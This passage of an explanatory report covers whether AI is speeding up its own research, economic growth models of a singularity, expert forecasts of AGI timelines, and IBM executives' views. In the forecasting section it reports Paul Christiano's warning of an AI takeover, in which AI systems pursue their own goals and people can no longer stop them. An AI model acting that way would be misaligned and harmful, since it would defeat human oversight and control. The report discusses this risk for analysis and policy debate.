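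Running more agents may not make up for poor judgement. Naam's evidence on groups of agents, described earlier, suggests that adding agents helps much less with hard problems than with many separate easy ones. Anthropic could still have sped up a lot, because most of its gain so far has come from AI helping people.

### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

A doubling in the pace of progress would confirm that AI speeds up AI research, but it wouldn't show that each speed-up leads to another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He asks what METR's findings imply about each step.

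Davidson changes his view most on how capability translates into labour. A moderate rise in test scores seems to have brought a large rise in useful research labour. If that continues, even modest improvements in the models could add a lot to the next round of research.

He changes his mind less about how far extra labour increases total research effort, because experiments still need chips. But if progress has become roughly twice as fast, some strict views about chip shortages must be wrong. Under the formula in the earlier section on chips, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double the speed of research. Cotra's calculation requires algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, which would reach or exceed that limit. An elasticity of 0.7 allows a speed-up of about five times, so a chip shortage could still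 stop the acceleration later. If the true overall speed-up is only 1.3 times, even an elasticity of 0.5 remains possible.

METR looked for such limits in algorithms, data, and the computing power used for training and experiments, and found no evidence of any that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind the conclusion. Davidson adds that many new algorithms may work only at a larger scale, in which case progress could slow if training compute stopped growing. Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period, so METR's data don't show what would happen if it stopped growing.

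The link from research effort to capability may also be stronger than Davidson had thought. Some of the recent acceleration happened because progress became easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, so the same effort achieved more. Davidson points out that people who accept that progress is faster but doubt that AI caused it have more reason to believe this explanation. Some evidence for a stronger feedback loop therefore remains even if AI didn't cause the acceleration, although the easy progress from one new method may soon end.

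Davidson concludes that METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon take over AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. The next year of AECI scores will help show whether it would. If Anthropic's best score rises by another 29 points by October 2027, AI will have sustained the faster pace even as improvements get harder to find. A rise of only 15 points would suggest that the acceleration was temporary. A rise of 40 points or more, without faster growth in computing power or staff, would be much better evidence that the speed-up is self-reinforcing.

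## Would an intelligence explosion transform the wider world?

An intelligence explosion would happen mainly in data centres. To transform the rest of the world, its results would have to reach farms, factories, hospitals and governments, where much of the work is physical and people make most of the decisions. Many arguments for a singularity assume that this step would be quick. Economists have studied this step with growth models, and their answers depend largely on how well an economy can do without the things AI can't speed up.

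### When automation makes growth explode

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that goes back to the spinning jenny. It distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

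If machines did all the work of producing goods, output would be proportional to the stock of machines, and

growth rate of output = g + sA − δ.

A is yearly output per unit of capital, g is the rate at which technology raises A, s is the share of output the economy invests, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If A starts at one-third, g is 2%, s is 20% and δ is 5%, output grows 3.7% a year at first, about 10% after 35 years and nearly 24% after 70. This is a slow Type I explosion. If the economy invested half its output instead, growth would start at almost 14%.

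A Type II explosion requires machines to do research as well, but not necessarily all of it. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. In the simplest case, where doubling technology doubles output, growth explodes if

b / [(1 − a)·β] > 1.

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the equation for the software loop, but for technology as a whole. If β is 1, machines need to do just over half the tasks in both production and research. If β is 3, a value economists have taken from the work of Bloom and colleagues, they need to do just over three-quarters. (The chapter's proof contained a mistake, which the economist Philip Trammell found and repaired.)

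This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, so doing more of one task can make up reasonably well for doing less of another. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that still need people eventually limit growth, and growth explodes only if machines can do every task. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the natural assumption for research. If it were above 1, accumulating machines would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without further automation.

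They also consider an intelligence explosion by dividing work into cognitive and physical tasks. Even with infinite machine intelligence, output would stay finite as long as it needed physical work that remained slow. Output would explode too if the superintelligence kept finding ways to speed up that work, but natural laws may prevent this. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and face a limit on how much heat they can turn into work.

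### How much could weak links hold back?

Charles Jones has since tried to put numbers on this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that limit the rest "weak links". Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

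where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They assume that half of all labour income, about a third of GDP, pays for work that could be done remotely on a computer. Doing all of that work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 19%. With σ at 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of σ. The calculation also leaves out the workers who would lose cognitive jobs, many of whom could move to the remaining tasks and raise output further.

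History gives some support to a low σ. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet average income in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't permanently raise that rate either, though all of these advances may have been needed to maintain it.

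Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which better machines lead to more research, which leads to better machines. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In a one-equation version of the fast case, which leaves out the detailed weak links, income becomes infinite after 23 years instead of about 40. If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, neither case ends in an explosion, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

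Jones's fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate, so the actual economy has already fallen behind it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) nevertheless argues that the case is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

The historical estimates behind both cases are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

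### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for early signs of an explosion in American data. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, companies produce things with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If they can easily substitute information capital for labour, that capital's share of income approaches 100% and growth keeps accelerating.

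In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising 200% a year. Almost all income goes to the owners of capital, but the economy is so large that workers' tiny share is still a lot of money.

The model implies that several trends should be visible before the singularity. Nordhaus tested for them using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

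| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, since the estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it has slowed since the 1950s |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, weakly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio has fallen slowly |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, weakly |
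| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

The data passed two of the six tests, and Nordhaus extended the trends in those two to estimate dates. In his model, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent rate, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. (His summary table gives 100 years, which is slightly later.) The other test puts the singularity more than a century away.

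Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post about an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper, counts four of the six predictions as rejected. Nordhaus's revised table lists one of those four as ambiguous rather than rejected. The final paper appeared in 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated all six tests with later data. The boom in data centres would probably improve the result on information capital, but heavy spending on computers doesn't show that they can replace workers.

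Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to a singularity. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job. Nordhaus observes that cutting an aircraft's pilots from two to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting them from one to none makes it infinite. Data from the years when every aircraft still needed a pilot could look normal until shortly before the change. The elasticity could also rise as AI improves, and Nordhaus sees no reason it should stay constant.

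### The case for fast change

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds, like Davidson's 2021 review of growth models, that explosive growth follows once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. In GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Growth in the model can rise far above its historical rate before AI does all the work, although the modelers have to assume how much computing power each further task requires.

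Trammell and Korinek find that growth rises dramatically in a wide range of models if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. Machines that only do research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. An intelligence explosion would therefore matter most to the economy if it quickly produced capable robots.

The physical loop, in which AI runs chip production, may be easier to sustain than the software one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the physical loop about an 80% chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress without help from the other loops, compared with about 50% for software. The physical loop can run without new ideas, but it needs land, materials and energy.

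### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous and companies have to prove that a system is safe.

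More intelligence doesn't always remove such delays. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Better models of the body might let regulators accept earlier signs of success, but regulators would first need trials showing that those signs are reliable. People also set the pace of lawmaking, building permits and elections.

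Supporters of fast change reply that the models behind the slow view leave out what makes AI different. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all kinds of work at once, though companies would have strong reasons to focus research on the tasks that hold them back. The model also doesn't include AI that improves itself, or a population of digital workers that can grow much faster than the human one.

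Adoption could also be faster than it was for electricity. A company made up mostly of AI agents would not have to retrain its staff or rebuild an old factory, and it could take customers from firms that were slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important delays are often outside the company. A hospital that could hire a thousand AI doctors overnight would still need permission to use them, and someone would have to be liable for their mistakes.

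Neither side can easily settle how far better technology can loosen physical limits. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, and he argues from this that scarce materials need not stop accelerating growth. But computing is an unusually favourable case, because a bit of information can be almost any size. No redesign will cut the heat needed to melt a tonne of steel a trillionfold.

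GDP may also be a poor measure of the change. When a product becomes very cheap, people may spend less of their income on it, and it then counts for less in GDP growth. Coey (2025) argues that slow GDP growth is therefore compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and greatly raising living standards. If AI made medical diagnosis almost free and highly accurate, people would live better and longer, but much of their spending might go to housing and personal care.

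### What has happened so far

In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37%.

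Productivity growth across the economy is similarly undramatic. An earlier 2026 post on Noahpinion calls it fairly robust but not amazing, and notes that most people still commute, sit at a computer and collect a salary much as before.

In software, a large gain at one step can shrink before it reaches customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, test the result and persuade people to use it. The weak-link models predict this pattern, although some of the extra code may be improving existing products in ways that releases and downloads don't measure.

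The clearest sign of change in employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping the staff they have. If so, total employment could look stable for some time after AI begins to replace people.

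These figures are strong evidence that very capable AI does not transform an economy immediately. Models that can prove famous theorems have existed for months, and profits, jobs and output still look fairly normal. The figures are much weaker evidence about systems that could do whole jobs without supervision, because weak-link economic models predict modest effects until the last difficult tasks are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths to explosion and stagnation are indistinguishable for 75 years.

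### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion may not matter much. AI is already improving quickly and steadily, and at this rate he expects it to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. Nobody counts its leap in mathematics over the past three years as an intelligence explosion, but a few more years like those might be hard to distinguish from an explosion for people living through them.

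Smith also doubts that the economy responds smoothly to smarter AI. A technology usually does little for an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises very fast for a while before levelling off. He cites studies of electrification and computerised machinery that found this pattern, and describes the result as many "little local Singularities".

This part of his argument is persuasive about where AI leads but less so about how fast. Suppose an economy has 100 equally large industries, each of which doubles its output once AI is good enough. If one industry doubles each year, the first year's growth rises by about one percentage point, and most people would notice little. If an intelligence explosion causes 20 industries to double in the same year, growth rises by 20 points. The economy ends up twice as large either way, but in the second case far more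 workers lose their old jobs at the same time, and governments have much less time to respond.

Charles Jones's work supports Smith on the danger of AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because production needs every link to hold, while breaking one link may be enough to cause a disaster. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could do little for economic growth and still help a criminal attack the financial system. Such a threat doesn't require an intelligence explosion or much automation of the wider economy.

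Smith is less convincing when he concludes that slowing AI down would hardly help with an explosion. He reasons that if progress ran at half speed, the explosion might come in 2037 instead of 2032, and safety researchers would still be unable to keep up once it started. But if they can do little after it starts, the years before it are their most valuable, and a slowdown would double their number. Smith also assumes that any possible explosion will happen. Whether AI improving its own software leads to an explosion may depend on how many chips are available for experiments and how quickly people let AI take over the research, and governments and companies can influence both.

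## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers within about a year. Earlier that year, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel had predicted AGI in 2050. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, but part of the gap between their dates is due to their forecasting different events.

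### Different events, different dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, distinguishes two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. The first could arrive some time before the second if skills outside AI research turned out to be harder to learn. Hardly any of these forecasters give a date for a singularity.

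Small changes in wording can also shift a forecast by decades. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks.

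In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. That requires one system to pass a handful of tests, such as holding a convincing conversation and doing well at school mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its date was about 22 years later, though part of that gap arises because different people answered. On a harder Metaculus question, which adds tasks such as assembling a model car, forecasters expected a qualifying system in October 2032.

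### The forecasts for 2027

Eli Lifland and colleagues published their update five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and expects the fastest progress, had previously given a superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi.

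The group reached its dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
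| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods used to estimate them rely on METR's report, Anthropic's figures, or both. If Anthropic's research has sped up less than METR thinks, most of the dates should be later.

The last method calls for particular caution because it keeps only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's figures, and so relies on the model's most unusual combinations of assumptions. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI's contribution alone would reach that speed-up by November 2026. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecasts showed slower progress.

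A result that surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should give the speed-up a probability of only about 18%. Lifland and colleagues instead looked for faults in their model. That is reasonable if they never fully trusted the 4%, and they also had other evidence of faster progress. But they say they published quickly and may have made errors.

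Paul Christiano forecasts a different event, an AI takeover, by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, leads the Alignment Research Center, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, in which he said there was "a high risk" of a takeover within three years. He also sees "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months, though he expects much of the risk to come later.

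Christiano has no quantitative model behind this and says that any number would be subjective. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). So "high risk" doesn't necessarily mean that he thinks a takeover is likely.

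His case for a short timescale relies mostly on AI's progress in mathematics. He argues that AI made more progress in the field in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he accepts machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but points out that it also attracts far more investment. He sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years. Infobae adds that within two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he called the data behind it low-confidence.

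METR's report can't be the main source of Christiano's alarm. In October, before it appeared, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quoted him as saying there was "a real chance" that within six to 18 months people would face AI systems they could not defeat in a fight. That forecast is about what AI systems could do, and a takeover would also require them to attempt it and people to fail to stop them in time.

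On 28 September, more than 20 researchers, writing in a personal capacity, published a paper with a more cautious warning through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the researchers argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They cite "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They estimate that once AI reached expert level, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

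Hinton and his co-authors don't claim that an intelligence explosion will happen. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), they think too little compute, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent one. They still want governments to prepare, with mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain work, because there may be no time after an explosion begins.

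### The forecasts for mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, gave 2047 on the same assumption. A median date of 2050 means a 50% chance of arrival by then, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%).

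AI Impacts asked some of its survey respondents about an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In the 2023 survey, 9% of those who answered thought the argument "quite likely" to be "broadly correct", 20% thought it "likely" and 24% "about even". The other 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

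Researchers were divided, and more of them doubted the argument than believed it. But they were judging what would follow if AI did nearly all the research, so we can't infer from their answers when they expected that to happen. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey, and people with strong views about AI's future may have been more willing to reply. The researchers answered before reasoning models existed.

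### Why some forecasters expect slower progress

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of a software explosion appeared in the discussion of chips, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that even if METR is right about the automation of AI research, its report contains no evidence about how easily an automated researcher could produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. That step may require data from other fields, which can take a long time to collect.

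He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Using a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. That would explain only about a quarter of the increase METR measured. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter as much as AI's help, which would require it to have grown at more than twice its usual rate.

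His other evidence is a survey of OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the latest AI models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. A sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. These figures make the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported hard to believe. But the OpenAI survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so 1.3 underestimates AI's total effect.

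Naam extends his criticism of benchmarks to the forecasts based on them, including predictions that AI will next year complete tasks that would take a person years. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. Arvind Krishna of IBM thinks today's technology has very little chance of reaching AGI.

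The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

The oldest forecasts came from people who found the idea of a singularity exciting. In the first, from 1965, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, which was too early by at least 26 years. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has only a few years left.

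Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI has held up better than most people expected. It falls between the Metaculus dates for easier and harder versions of general AI. His record on particular technologies is much less impressive, as his forecasts for 2009 showed, and events so far are not a good test of his 2045 date for the Singularity. We should also expect a few old forecasts to look good by chance, because many people have made them and we mostly remember the ones that still seem plausible.

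More recent errors have often been underestimates of AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute suggests that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

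This is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panels forecast, but we can't infer how much earlier from it, because benchmarks may overstate progress on ordinary work.

AI specialists have also underestimated its progress. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, thezvi writes. His forecast was much too low if METR's central estimate is right, but not far off if the true figure is near the lower end of METR's range.

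Kokotajlo's record is unusually detailed. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges it remarkably accurate, with a few exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first success at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never arrived. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

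That next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. It describes coding agents that speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion in 2027, with superintelligence by early 2028. When the AI Futures Project later graded it, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts points out that this figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The revenue of leading AI companies was at 80% of the prediction and has since risen above it.

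The group's forecasts moved later and then earlier again.

| Forecast made | What the AI Futures Project expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, an intelligence explosion in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates |
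| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the December delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. If METR is right, that estimate now looks too low, and the group may have overcorrected.

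Some of the press coverage made the winter change look bigger than it was. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. *AI 2027* described the year its authors thought most likely for the explosion, while the later figures are medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance. If a forecaster thinks a milestone could come soon but might also take many decades, the median can be years later than the most likely date. Longterm Wiki lists several newspapers that confused the two. Kokotajlo said at the time that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

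### How independent are the forecasters?

The people with the shortest forecasts mostly know one another and use the same evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field as a small world and reports that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. He discussed METR's findings in his lectures, and the AI Futures Project calls METR's report the biggest influence on its new forecast. We therefore shouldn't count warnings of rapid progress from Christiano, Kokotajlo and Cotra as three separate pieces of evidence, even though each has thought about the question for years.

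METR depends on Anthropic for access. It said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time of the study. But one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR has since changed its rules so that staff who receive such an offer must withdraw. In May it acknowledged that some staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. These connections matter more than usual because outsiders can't check the evidence Anthropic removed, though they don't show that METR exaggerated.

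Financial interests could push a forecast either way. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that raise money on the promise of very capable AI, though warnings about those systems may also bring the companies stricter regulation. Jonas Vollmer, who contributed to *AI 2027*, worked for an investment firm that had invested early in Anthropic. Urgency helps AI safety organisations raise donations. Infobae reports that Gizmodo made this point about the recent warnings but considered it cynical to explain them by fundraising alone. It is safest to examine the data behind each forecast and check whether somebody with different interests has found the same thing.

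The closest thing to such a check is research that OpenAI published about two weeks after METR's report, using richer data. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, although many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The two companies may really differ, so this doesn't rule out a doubling at Anthropic. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's research automation results look closer to OpenAI's.

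Most of the sharp changes after METR's report came from people who were already worried about an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its dates in the spring, and the Metaculus figures are from July, so neither shows whether a broader group found the report convincing.

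## How has IBM's leadership framed the question?

IBM's chief executives don't seem to have made any public prediction about the technological singularity by name. They have answered narrower questions about whether machines will take over, whether today's technology can reach AGI, and whether AI companies can earn back what they spend on data centres. Each answer addresses part of the argument for a singularity without settling it.

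### Rometty at Davos in 2017

Ginni Rometty ran IBM when its best-known AI product was Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and which IBM was now selling to cancer doctors. *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* (Zillman, 2017) describes two interviews she gave at the World Economic Forum in January 2017. Rometty said Watson could sometimes spot cancer better than a panel of human experts. When the moderator asked what humans would do if a computer could do all that, she replied that AI would add to human work, not replace it. She disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because of its baggage and called such systems "cognitive". WRAL TechWire quotes her describing "a symbiotic relationship" in which people stay in control.

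IBM made a bolder claim in a published set of principles, writing that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", according to IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won't attain consciousness*.

An intelligence explosion needs machines that do useful research, whether or not they experience anything, so it could happen even if IBM was right about consciousness. Independent agency matters more. IBM's claim about it may still hold if the phrase means choosing one's own goals, but if it means working for long periods without a person directing each step, IBM now sells products for it. In May 2026, Computer Weekly's *IBM* reported that the company had announced software for running swarms of autonomous agents within limits the customer sets.

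When Rometty promised that people would stay in control, she was describing how IBM meant to design its own products. Zillman pointed out that the promise would hold everywhere only if other companies agreed. IBM was too optimistic about Watson. Rometty's successor, Arvind Krishna, said in The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans* that choosing healthcare so early had been "inappropriate", and that IBM had offered one monolithic system when engineers wanted parts they could adapt.

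### Krishna on takeover and digital workers

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since 2020, told analysts in May 2025 that the idea of AI becoming autonomous and taking over was "ludicrous", according to AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI*. He expected companies to have ten digital workers for every human one, but thought a company with no human staff was far-fetched. He also doubted that within the next ten years AI would understand what motivates a particular client.

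Krishna gave the analysts no argument against a takeover. Ruling one out wouldn't rule out very fast progress, since obedient machines could also speed up research. His ratio of ten digital workers to one human would be dramatic if it applied to AI laboratories. If each digital worker did as much as a human researcher, and progress depended equally on labour and experiments, eleven times as much labour would make research about 3.3 times as fast. Krishna clearly had less capable workers in mind, because he expected AI to improve the speed and cost of innovation by only 30% to 60% over two years. When IBM measured the effect on 5,000 people, it found a 10% gain in programming productivity.

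Krishna's forecasts about programming have been too low. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Krishna thought 20% to 30% was more likely, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language report *Генеральный директор IBM считает, что ИИ не заменит программистов*. He was probably closer than Amodei over those months. But by November 2026, AI was generating nearly half of IBM's code, he told journalists in an interview reported by Rediff. Anthropic's share had passed 80% in May.

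### A chance of 0 to 1%

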